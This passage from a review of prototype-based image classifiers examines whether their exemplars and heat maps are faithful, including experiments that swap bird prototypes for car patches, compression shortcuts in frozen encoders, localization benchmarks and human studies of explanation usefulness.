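Projection is supposed to link each prototype to something a user can recognize. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how reliable this link is. They trained ProtoViT, the prototype network for vision transformers, to recognize the 200 bird species. They then replaced each prototype with the most similar patches from photographs of cars and refitted the model. In a second version, the replacements came from 13 bird species that aren't in the dataset.

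The table gives the accuracy on bird photographs, averaged over five runs. For the last column, the car photographs were divided at random among the bird species, and each species' prototypes could come only from its own share.

| Encoder | Original birds | Other bird species | Cars, best match | Cars, random shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 68.6% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 77.1% |
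| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 74.5% |

Using car prototypes lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points with CaiT-XXS-24, and by 6.7 points with DeiT-Tiny, the smallest encoder. The resulting explanations are absurd. One model identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Others matched blue birds with blue car parts.

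This works for two reasons. First, the replacements are close to the originals in the representation space. A black car door and a black wing can have similar tokens, so the new prototype gives roughly the same scores as the old one. The lower accuracy with random shares fits this explanation, since with fewer patches to choose from, the matches are worse.

The second reason is that the final weights can adapt. Suppose clay-colored sparrows typically have a similarity of 0.6 to a certain car door and 0.4 to a certain headlight, and Brewer's sparrows have the reverse. If the door counts toward the first species and the headlight toward the second, the head classifies both correctly, although neither bird looks like either car part. Classification only requires similarities that differ between species, and about 2,000 prototypes provide many such differences to combine, as in the head with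 random prototypes in the previous section.

As with random prototypes, high accuracy is not evidence that the exemplars are meaningful, and neither is projection. Each car prototype is exactly the token of a real car patch, so the explanation is correct about what the head compares, but it doesn't show the user what the bird and the car have in common.

The original bird exemplars may still have been informative, since Baniecki and Biecek deliberately changed the prototypes, and a bird's head matched with another bird's head may well reflect a real resemblance. But a user would have trouble telling whether it does. Few people would notice a bird of the wrong species among the exemplars, though anyone would notice a car, and the wrong-species replacements preserved accuracy about as well as the cars did. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to find a resemblance when they expect one.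 They also found that someone who tampers with a prototype network can make it give wrong answers while its explanations still look plausible.

### Would it help to drop projection?

PIP-Net has no projection step, so this kind of substitution doesn't apply to it, though Baniecki and Biecek think a similar attack might be possible. *This Looks Like Those* also omits projection, because each ball already contains real patches. *ProtoSolo* (2025), which scores each class by its single best-matching prototype, omits it to avoid the accuracy loss it can cause.

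Janusz and colleagues criticize PIP-Net and similar models because, without projection, their prototypes may not correspond to any real training patch. Their own model, ProtoQuant, first learns a set of vectors, called a codebook, by repeatedly moving each vector closer to the frozen tokens most similar to it. The vectors end up among real tokens but don't have to equal any of them. ProtoQuant then learns how the vectors relate to the classes.

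Dropping projection also means that someone has to choose a collection of images to search for neighbors, and if the collection contains only cars, the neighbors will be cars. Baniecki and Biecek recommend considering concept bottleneck models instead, which first predict named features, such as "red feet", and then use them to predict the class. The names come from labels, so nobody can swap them for car parts in the same way. But someone has to supply the labels or a reliable way of generating them, and the model can only use features that have a name.

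### Which of these problems does a frozen encoder avoid?

A frozen encoder can't learn new shortcuts from the bird dataset, so a head could exploit only the traces of compression already in the tokens.

Many encoders' outputs contain traces of how an image was compressed. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 frozen encoders by compressing photographs at one of six settings and training a linear classifier to identify the setting from the encoder's output. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, but the classifier could exceed 80% with encoders trained on captioned images, such as CLIP. Its accuracy was generally lowest with self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2.

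These traces also affect which images count as similar. Ramos and colleagues classified each test photograph by its nearest neighbors among the training photographs. In one version, only training photographs of the correct class had the same compression as the test photograph. In the other, only those of the wrong classes did. For some encoders, accuracy differed considerably between the two versions. CLIP-type encoders were again affected most, and self-supervised ones least.

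The type of camera used can also affect which photographs an encoder matches. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph of each pair to search for the other. When all the incorrect candidates came from the same type of camera as the search photograph, one encoder's success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85%. To a user, a match based partly on the camera would look like a match based on the object.

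Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced the problem to pretraining. Photographs of different subjects tend to come from different cameras and settings. In a large collection of captioned web images, for instance, football pictures have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test whether such links matter, the researchers assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often images in the class used it. The more closely compression tracked the class, the more the trained encoder revealed about compression, and also about resizing and the make of the camera. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell when the link was strong. The ProtoPNets had much the same problem, but here it arises before anyone attaches a head. Freezing the encoder therefore prevents it from learning shortcuts in the new dataset but doesn't remove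 the ones it learned in pretraining.

Pretraining can also reduce the traces. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly changing colors, blurring images and converting some to gray during training made an encoder much less sensitive to compression and cameras. DINOv2 uses the same alterations, which may explain its good results. For encoders that were already trained, Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer, trained to hide the compression setting while keeping the output close to the original. This reduced the traces in CLIP-type, supervised and self-supervised encoders. Such a layer could serve as a linear adapter between a frozen encoder and a prototype head.

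Freezing the encoder offers no obvious protection against crafted noise, because the attack changes only the photograph. The attack requires access to the encoder, which anyone can download if it is public. Once the encoder is frozen, it can also no longer be adversarially trained.

Janusz and colleagues provide some related evidence by comparing prototype models on a benchmark that alters an image outside the area where a prototype matches, then measures how much the match changes. Whether the highlighted area is correct is a separate problem. The table shows results for six models, three of which keep the encoder frozen.

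| Model | Encoder | Change in match | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Trained | 23.70 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| TesNet | Trained | 3.40 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoViT | Trained | 2.92 | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | Frozen | 6.80 | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | Frozen | 0.07 | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| InfoDisent | Frozen | 0.11 | 83.7% | 67.2% |

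Both versions of ProtoQuant kept their accuracy better than the trained models. But InfoDisent, which also leaves its encoder unchanged, lost more accuracy than any other model. The convolutional version of ProtoQuant also had less stable matches than TesNet or ProtoViT. Freezing the encoder alone therefore doesn't make a head stable. ProtoQuant's very small change with DeiT-Small may also be partly due to its sharp softmax, which can keep a match near its maximum even when the underlying similarity shifts.

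An example is just as ambiguous when the network is frozen, because a frozen token mixes color, shape and texture as much as a trained one. Studying this ambiguity takes less compute, though, because researchers could store the tokens of altered photographs, like those of Nauta and colleagues, and reuse them for every head.

Nobody appears to have repeated the noise, compression or car experiments with a prototype head on a frozen general-purpose encoder. The compression experiment would be the easiest to repeat, because it needs only compressed and uncompressed versions of the same photographs. If the results of Ramos and colleagues also hold for prototype heads, a head on CLIP should lose more accuracy than one on DINOv2 when the compression marks disappear.

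The outcome of the car experiment is harder to predict. An encoder trained on all kinds of images may place cars and birds farther apart than one fine-tuned only on birds, which would make good replacements harder to find. But a head with many prototypes and final weights that can be refit could still compensate for poor replacements. A head that takes the label of the nearest prototype has no final weights to refit, so comparing the two kinds of head would show how much of the accuracy comes from the weights and how much from the resemblance between the patches.

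## Does the highlighted region show where the evidence lies?

Besides an exemplar, a prototype head usually shows the user a heat map, which is the prototype's enlarged similarity map. The map only shows which token was similar to the prototype, and a token can contain information from anywhere in the image. If a sparrow's crown lights up, the user will assume that the crown's pixels produced the match, but the match may have come from pixels elsewhere.

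### How information moves between positions

In a convolutional network, the receptive field of a vector is the part of the image that can influence it. In a layer of 3 × 3 filters, the output at each position depends on that position and its direct neighbors. After two such layers the receptive field is 5 × 5 positions, and after ten it is 21 × 21. Layers that shrink the grid make the receptive field grow faster. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that for most encoders used in prototype networks, the average receptive field covers 100% of the image at the layer whose output is compared with the prototypes. The smallest average, in VGG-19, is about 70%. ProtoPNet nevertheless draws its box around the top 5% of values in the enlarged map.

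In a vision transformer, self-attention gives every patch token access to all the others from the first layer, so each token's receptive field is the whole image. Suppose a crown patch has the token (1, 0), a grass patch has (0, 1), and an attention layer mixes them. The new crown token is 60% crown and 40% grass, or (0.6, 0.4), and the new grass token is 80% crown and 20% grass, or (0.8, 0.2). A prototype at (1, 0), which stands for a striped crown, has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the new crown token and 0.97 with the new grass token, so the heat map peaks on the grass. If the mixing weights stay the same, replacing the grass with something whose token is (0, −1) leaves the similarity at that position at 0.97, while replacing the crown with more grass lowers it to 0.

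A receptive field shows only which pixels could influence a token, not which ones do. Many transformers' patch tokens keep a lot of local information, and DINOv2's keep enough of it to outline objects. How far researchers can trust a heat map therefore depends on the encoder, and they have to test it.

### Background tokens that describe the whole image

Some patch tokens are known to contain information from elsewhere in the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in large vision transformers, including DINOv2, a few patch tokens have much larger norms than the rest, and most of these come from plain background patches. They contain more information about the whole image and less about their own patch than ordinary tokens do. This is probably because a patch of empty sky, for example, adds little to what its neighbors already show, so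 the network loses almost nothing by overwriting that patch's token.

This could badly mislead users of a prototype head. If the token for a patch of sky contains information about the species, a prototype can match it, and the explanation will highlight the sky. Cosine similarity doesn't screen out such tokens, because it ignores vector length.

To address this, Darcet and colleagues trained the network with extra register tokens, like the four in DINOv3. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) describes them as placeholders that let the network do internal computation without distorting the image tokens. Adding four registers increases computation by less than 2%. ProtoS-ViT and ProtoFM use a version of DINOv2 that also has registers.

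*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds registers to encoders released without them, with no further training. It also finds that a single constructed token can reproduce most of the effect that four trained registers have on DINOv2's other tokens (the cosine similarity between the two effects was 0.834). The paper suggests that the main role of registers may be to hold large activations. If so, one added token might be enough to clean up a frozen encoder's maps.

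However, registers don't stop ordinary patch tokens from exchanging information, and in the experiment by Vilas and colleagues, the tokens got most of their class information from such exchanges.

### Restoring and deleting pixels

Carmichael and colleagues tested heat maps by starting with random noise and restoring the original image's pixels one at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest. If the map is right, the prototype's similarity should soon return to its original value. They compared ProtoPNet's enlarged map with a corrected one, which assigns each similarity score to the entire receptive field of its vector. The table shows how much of the image they had to restore for bird classifiers that use different layers.

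| Encoder and layer | Average receptive field | Accuracy | Restored, corrected map | Restored, enlarged map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 32.0% | 55.5% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 92.9% |
| ResNet-50, third block | 69.8% | 76.6% | 72.8% | 97.8% |

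With VGG-13, the enlarged map ranked the pixels so badly that 84% of the image had to be restored to recover the match, although the average vector could depend on only about 10% of the image. The corrected map does better in every row, but it can't be more precise than the receptive field. Carmichael and colleagues therefore built PixPNet, which uses earlier layers to keep the receptive field small. This lowers accuracy, from 80.1% to 75.3% among the VGG encoders as the receptive field shrinks from 70% to 10% of the image.

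"Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks" calls PixPNet the only prototype network that truly localizes object parts. This is fair for the versions with small receptive fields, but the most accurate version, at 81.8%, has an average receptive field of 100% of the image. The receptive-field correction also doesn't help with a frozen vision transformer, since it would highlight the whole image for every prototype.

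Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, took the opposite approach and deleted pixels. Using ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on images of birds and cars, they compared the enlarged maps with two methods that trace a similarity score back through the network to the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over many noisy copies of the image. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) divides the score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. If a map is faithful, deleting the pixels it ranks highest should sharply reduce the similarity. They deleted at most 2% of each image so that it would still resemble a photograph. Both tracing methods were more faithful than the enlarged maps.

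They also used outlines of the birds to measure how much of each highlighted patch lay on the bird. The enlarged maps often made a model appear to rely on the background. In one example, ProtoTree seemed to compare tree branches, but the tracing methods showed that it was also using the bird. A user relying on the enlarged map might have rejected a sound prototype. A user could also accept a flawed one, because an imprecise map can hide a real dependence on something irrelevant, such as a watermark.

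The outlines alone can't show which map is right. Turbé and colleagues point out that a model may use a bird's surroundings to identify it, so a map that highlights the background isn't necessarily wrong. The deletion test is better evidence because it checks the maps against the model's own similarity scores.

### Changing the image outside the box

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark that Janusz and colleagues later used for ProtoQuant. It changes only the part of the image outside the highlighted region. For each test photograph, Sacha and colleagues took the best-matching prototype and drew a box around the top 10% of its enlarged map. They then searched, in 40 small steps, for noise outside the box that would weaken the match. If the evidence were entirely inside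 the box, the noise would have no effect.

The table shows results for four networks with a ResNet-34 encoder, trained on the bird photographs. "Box shift" is 0% if the new box coincides with the old one and 100% if they don't overlap. ProtoPool is a network whose classes share prototypes.

| Model | Box shift | Similarity lost | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
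| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |

All four networks depended on pixels outside the box. Receptive field size seems to be part of the reason. With VGG-16, which has a narrower receptive field, ProtoPNet lost 7.0% of its similarity instead of 23.7%.

The similarity column isn't a fair comparison between models, though. TesNet lost much less similarity than ProtoPNet, even when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training losses. They suspect the reason is its similarity function, which projects tokens onto prototypes instead of measuring distance. The choice of function can have a large effect. If noise moves a token of length 1 from a squared distance of 0.02 to 0.05 from its prototype, ProtoPNet's log-distance similarity falls from 3.93 to 3.04, a loss of 23%, while the cosine falls from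 0.99 to 0.975, a loss of 1.5%. The box shift should be less sensitive to the similarity function, and by that measure TesNet's lead is much smaller.

Sacha and colleagues also tried two remedies. One covers random rectangles of the training images with gray or noise. The other runs each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region masked, and penalizes any change in the similarity map. Together they reduced ProtoPNet's box shift to 8.5% and its similarity loss to 1.7%, without lowering accuracy on ordinary photographs. ProtoPool's box shift fell only from 31.8% to 30.0%. Both remedies retrain the encoder, so with a frozen encoder they could change only the adapter and the prototypes.

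### Does the noise test measure location?

Turbé and colleagues object that this benchmark measures robustness to adversarial noise, not whether the highlighted region contains the evidence. A network could resist the noise without keeping local information in its tokens. They are right that a good score is weak evidence of correct location. For example, ProtoQuant's matches on a frozen DeiT-Small encoder hardly changed under the noise, even though that encoder is a transformer, whose attention layers mix information across tokens.

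A bad score on the benchmark is more informative than a good one. If changing pixels outside the box weakens the match, then the match depended on those pixels. Sacha and colleagues define misalignment as the largest change in similarity that any edit outside the box can cause. Their noise search gives only a lower bound on it, so a good score doesn't rule out a misleading heat map. Even a bad score doesn't show how much the outside pixels matter in ordinary photographs, because the search is designed to find a network's weakest points.

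Turbé and colleagues also think that the pixel-restoring test measures how faithful an explanation is in general, not whether it is spatially aligned. They conclude that no existing metric can guarantee alignment by itself, so they use a set of metrics.

### Birds with removable parts

Most of these metrics come from the framework that Hesse and colleagues published in 2023 with FunnyBirds, the computer-generated birds mentioned earlier. The 50 species differ only in their beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. Researchers can remove a part and leave the rest of the image as it was, which they can't easily do with a photograph. Turbé and colleagues used the framework to measure five properties:

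- **Correctness:** the importance that the explanation gives each part matches the drop in the class score when researchers remove that part.
- **Completeness:** the explanation covers everything that the prediction depends on.
- **Contrastivity:** the explanation marks the parts that distinguish the class from others.
- **Consistency:** each prototype marks the same body part in different images.
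- **Stability:** a prototype still marks that part after researchers add noise too faint to see.

To calculate a part's importance, they distribute each prototype's contribution to the class score over that prototype's similarity map. If a prototype contributes 6 points and 70% of its map lies on the beak, the beak gets 4.2 points. The first three scores therefore test the highlighted locations directly.

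The table combines results for ProtoS-ViT with later results that Turbé and colleagues published with ProtoFM. ST-ProtoPNet extends ProtoPNet with prototypes near the boundaries between classes. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Encoder | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoS-ViT | Frozen | 92 | 61 | 99 | 74 | 99 |
| ProtoFM | Frozen | 94 | 72 | 99 | 65 | 99 |
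| ST-ProtoPNet | Trained | 70 | 52 | 64 | 55 | 99 |
| PIP-Net | Trained | 61 | 58 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| ProtoViT | Trained | 68 | 75 | 92 | 0 | 98 |

PIP-Net has perfect consistency and no contrastivity. It classified 99% of the birds correctly, so it must have used the parts that distinguish the species, but its explanations didn't highlight them. Turbé and colleagues think the encoder collected information from across the image in certain tokens, with no direct relation to the patches at those positions. In their earlier run, PIP-Net's explanation was a single patch that didn't touch any part of the bird. Contrastivity in that run was 1%, and they couldn't calculate consistency. Such a model can seem very reliable to someone who looks only at the highlighted patches, because each prototype keeps matching similar-looking patches.

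ProtoViT has the opposite problem. Its explanations mark the right parts overall, but individual prototypes move from one body part to another. Each prediction also involves an average of 504 prototypes, compared with six for ProtoFM, so a user would see only a tiny part of the explanation.

Correctness is ProtoS-ViT's weakest score. When Turbé and colleagues removed a body part, the matching prototype disappeared, which is good evidence that the map was in the right place. But the contributions of the other prototypes increased, so the class score fell less than the explanation implied. They see this as useful redundancy. It could also mean that the missing part had been influencing the tokens of the remaining parts, so those tokens weren't purely local. Normalization inside the head could produce the same effect, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

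### Is it the encoder, the freezing or the head?

The models in the table differ in more than whether their encoders are frozen. For example, PIP-Net used a small convolutional network, while ProtoS-ViT used a large transformer. Turbé and colleagues therefore ran further tests with the base size of DINOv2. They trained ProtoS-ViT once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable, and retrained PIP-Net with the same type of encoder. The preservation check tests whether the model keeps its prediction when only the parts marked as important remain, and the deletion check tests whether the prediction changes when those parts are removed.

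| Score (%) | ProtoS-ViT, frozen | ProtoS-ViT, trained | PIP-Net, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96 | 95 | 99 |
| Preservation check | 96 | 90 | 43 |
| Deletion check | 95 | 87 | 39 |
| Correctness | 63 | 76 | 70 |
| Contrastivity | 99 | 95 | 0 |
| Consistency | 70 | 57 | 100 |

PIP-Net's contrastivity stays at zero with DINOv2, so its convolutional encoder didn't cause the zero score. ProtoS-ViT still reaches 95% when its encoder is trainable, so freezing isn't the main cause of its high score. The difference between the two models must come mostly from how their heads are designed and trained. PIP-Net's training rewards assigning a patch to the same prototype in two altered versions of an image, but that reward doesn't require the patch to contain the evidence for the species. Nobody has reported these scores for PIP-Net on a frozen encoder, where training couldn't move the evidence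 to new positions.

Freezing seems to help somewhat. Turbé and colleagues write that training the encoder makes the explanations much worse. This fits the 13-point drop in consistency, but most of the other scores fall by less than ten points, and correctness rises by 13. If the head's adapter processes each token separately, freezing preserves whatever alignment the encoder already has, but it can't correct misplaced tokens.

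A result on chest X-rays suggests that this may matter outside FunnyBirds. Turbé and colleagues trained ProtoS-ViT to detect pneumonia, using a frozen encoder pretrained on biomedical images. A clinician found that the prototypes for pneumonia consistently lay within the lungs, often on the white areas that doctors look for. The prototypes for healthy patients lay outside the lungs and had no obvious medical meaning. Turbé and colleagues suggest that these prototypes raise the score for "no pneumonia" by default. Alternatively, the tokens outside the lungs may contain information about the whole image, like the background tokens that Darcet and colleagues found. Editing the lungs and checking whether the matches outside them change would help decide between these explanations.

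### Why PIP-Net does well in another evaluation

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, rated PIP-Net much more favorably. They compared it with ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on four image datasets, using 22 metrics, 13 of them new. All three models had a ResNet-50 encoder and a 7 × 7 grid. PIP-Net had the best results overall, including on contrastivity.

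Contrastivity means different things in the two evaluations. For Schlinge and colleagues, it means that a model's prototypes differ from each other, for example by responding at different positions. Five prototypes that match five different patches of grass could do well on this measure, but they would fail in FunnyBirds because grass doesn't distinguish the species.

Schlinge and colleagues also changed the image outside the highlighted region, but they used random noise instead of noise designed to weaken the match, which avoids part of the objection to Sacha and colleagues' benchmark. PIP-Net's explanations again held up best, but PIP-Net is trained to ignore small changes in an image, so the result may reflect its robustness more than where its evidence lies. Schlinge and colleagues also used a different explanation method, PRP, which traces each match back to the pixels and can reveal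 evidence outside the patch where the similarity map peaks.

In the study, all three models had low consistency on real birds. A prototype typically covered several body parts across the test set, even when it seemed to show a clear concept in a single photograph. By contrast, PIP-Net had a perfect score on FunnyBirds, although the formulas, encoders and images all differ. The study doesn't include transformers, partly because suitable visualization methods weren't available, so it offers little guidance for heads on DINOv2 or DINOv3.

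Elhadri and colleagues found no consensus on how to evaluate the explanations of prototype models. For a head on a frozen transformer, two edits would at least test the location directly. Researchers could replace the highlighted patch with a similar-sized piece of another photograph and recompute the similarity at that position. They could then restore the patch, replace its surroundings, and recompute the similarity again. If the match disappears after the first edit and survives the second, the evidence was in the highlighted patch. In the example with the crown and the grass, the result would be the reverse. The replacements should look natural, since an encoder may respond to a visible seam as well as to the missing bird.

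## Do the explanations help people?

A person who sees two matched patches may find the match convincing, correctly predict the model's answer from it, or make a better decision because of it, but one of these outcomes doesn't guarantee the others. A convincing match on a sparrow's crown can accompany a wrong answer, and someone who can predict that the model will answer "Brewer's sparrow" may not know whether that answer is right.

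### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran the first human study of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in *HIVE*. They recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned 50 to each of 19 studies. For comparison, they included two methods that explain predictions with heat maps alone. GradCAM marks the image regions that influenced an ordinary network's prediction, and BagNet scores small regions separately and adds up the scores.

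The table covers the studies that used the CUB-200-2011 bird photographs. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. In the other, they saw four predictions for one photograph, each with an explanation, and picked the correct one. The figures for the second task come from photographs the model had classified correctly, and random guessing would score 25%.

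| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right choice out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

ProtoPNet's explanations gave people some useful information, since people believed its correct predictions 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, the largest difference in the table. But they still believed more than half of the wrong ones. In the four-way choice, GradCAM's plain heat maps helped more than ProtoPNet's exemplars. Kim and colleagues didn't run this task with photographs that the prototype models got wrong, although users most need help with those. When GradCAM's network was wrong, people chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

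Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in incorrect predictions. People in their study did trust many incorrect predictions, but the study doesn't show that the explanations increased this trust, because no group judged predictions without them. Such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions, since the species names were hidden.

Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). The result for ProtoPNet is less clear. Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation in which a negative value means agreement, and found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither was statistically significant, but the p-values are consistent with a comparison of only ten ranks, which could easily miss a moderate relationship.

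People valued the explanations more than these results seem to justify. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before switching to it in a low-risk setting, and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one. They rated their own understanding slightly lower after seeing their scores.

### Why a wrong match can look right

Kim and colleagues attribute people's trust in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence that fits what one already believes. Prototype explanations encourage this bias because the display shows two patches as a match and leaves the viewer to work out how they are alike.

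*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) shows how the display can contribute to misunderstanding. In one of its examples, a prototype's heat map lies on the background, but the rectangle that ProtoPNet draws around it also includes part of the subject. Suppose a bird photograph matches such a prototype and is marked with the same kind of rectangle. A viewer who sees part of a wing in both rectangles would conclude that the model compared the wings, when it actually compared the water behind them.

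Elhadri and colleagues give another example, a ProtoPNet that estimates housing prices from pictures of neighborhoods. Its patches are large enough to contain several things, so a viewer who expects expensive neighborhoods to be greener may notice the trees in both patches, even if the model responded to something else.

Davoodi and colleagues replaced the rectangles with outlines around the areas where the heat map exceeded 70%. The outlines exclude much of the irrelevant content, but the viewer still has to guess which feature inside the outline matters, as with the red-eye prototype that Nauta and colleagues studied.

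### Good prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi and colleagues also criticized *HIVE* for asking people to rate similarity on a scale, since people interpret the points of a scale differently. In their own experiments on Mechanical Turk, participants who had passed a qualification test compared two items and could answer "both" or "none". The models classified birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives, and all used a ResNet-18 encoder.

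The experiments asked three things:

- **Prototypes:** does the marked region show an identifying part of the subject, and nothing else? (1,304 pairs of prototypes)
- **Matches:** do the marked regions of the prototype and the new photograph show the same concept? (1,984 pairs of matches)
- **Predictions:** which class did the model choose, given its ten strongest matches? (607 explanations)

| Model | Acceptable prototypes | Similar matches | Model's answer predicted |
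|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

TesNet has the best prototypes by far, but people accepted fewer than half of its matches. So a good prototype can still match a patch that doesn't look like it. Strict judging may partly explain the low acceptance rate. Davoodi and colleagues also tested ACE, which groups similar image regions without building a classifier, and people accepted only 30.6% of its pairs.

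A classifier can be accurate even when its matches don't look alike, as with the car patches that Baniecki and Biecek used as bird prototypes. TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with just one prototype for each of the seven animal classes, although its matches showed very little similarity.

The last two columns show that people judged only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches to be similar, yet predicted its answer 96% of the time. This is probably because each match came with a class number and a relative strength, so participants could find the most frequent number without looking at the pictures. ProtoPool's results fit this explanation. Its prototypes belong to several classes, so each match came with three numbers, and people predicted its answer only about half the time.

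The prediction task also left out the harder cases. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes alone gave the same answer as the full model. Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on the bird photographs met this condition.

A more demanding test is to ask people to predict what a model will do in a new situation. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this with two groups of 25 people and a program that had learned to drive in a racing game. The prototypes were typical situations from the game. The paper concludes that they helped people anticipate the program's failures but didn't increase people's overall confidence. These prototypes explain a sequence of actions instead of a classification, so the result may not apply to prototype heads.

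### Two studies with frozen encoders

Kim et al. and Davoodi et al. tested models that normally train their encoders. Turbé et al. ran a small user study of ProtoS-ViT, which keeps its encoder frozen. For each of the 26 prototypes it learned on FunnyBirds, the user looked at up to 100 images and noted which body part the prototype marked. Twenty-one prototypes marked the same part every time, and the least consistent did so 83% of the time.

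Turbé and colleagues don't say how many people took part, and they didn't test another model for comparison. FunnyBirds also makes the task easy, because the birds differ in only five parts. The study is good evidence that the prototypes consistently marked recognizable parts, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to predict the model's answers or identify birds with the model's help.

In Song and colleagues' test of ProtoSSL, seven final-year medical students trained to read ECGs evaluated explanations from two models. One was ProtoSSL with its encoder and learned prototypes frozen, and the other was a prototype network trained from scratch on labeled ECGs. The explanations covered 20 recordings with four diagnoses, and the students did not know which model had produced each explanation.

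| Students' judgment | ProtoSSL, frozen | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Prototype and recording match convincingly | 82.9% | 67.9% |

Both differences have a p-value of 0.0156, the lowest possible in this test with seven people, so every student must have favored ProtoSSL on both questions. Yet the label-trained network classified more accurately, with an AUC of 0.900 against 0.881. Training for accuracy can evidently produce prototypes that doctors find less typical.

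This doesn't show that freezing the encoder caused the improvement, because ProtoSSL had also learned from a large collection of unlabeled ECGs. Song and colleagues used only recordings that both models had classified correctly, so the students' approval isn't evidence that they would notice a mistake.

### Do doctors make better decisions?

Expert approval can depend on what the model predicts. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated ProtoPNet's explanations for breast masses. She found 89% of the explanations for malignant predictions convincing, but only 50% of those for benign predictions. These ratings are one person's opinion, and they don't show whether the explanations would have changed her diagnoses.

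*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) measured whether a prototype network improved people's decisions. Eight medical professionals, none of them specialists in reading EEGs (recordings of brain activity), sorted 100 recordings into six categories, once with the network's help and once without. The sessions were two weeks apart, in random order. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight people did better with help.

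However, the professionals were given both a similar recording and the model's probabilities for each category. They could have improved just by following the probabilities, so the study shows that the whole system helped, but not that the prototypes did.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separated the effect of a model's explanations from the effect of its predictions. Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images, first without help, then with the predictions of an adapted ProtoPNet, and finally with both its predictions and its explanations.

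| Help | Average error | Confidence (1–5) | Estimates within the model's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 days | 3.18 | 35% |
| Predictions | 15.7 days | 3.33 | 70% |
| Predictions and explanations | 14.3 days | 3.39 | 73% |

The predictions account for 7.8 of the 9.2 days of improvement. The remaining 1.4 days are not statistically significant, but with ten people the study couldn't rule out a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published change for each participant, runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may also have contributed.

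Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six participants improved, three of them by more than five days, and four got worse, two of them by more than four days. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve. Nothing Nicolson and colleagues knew about the participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

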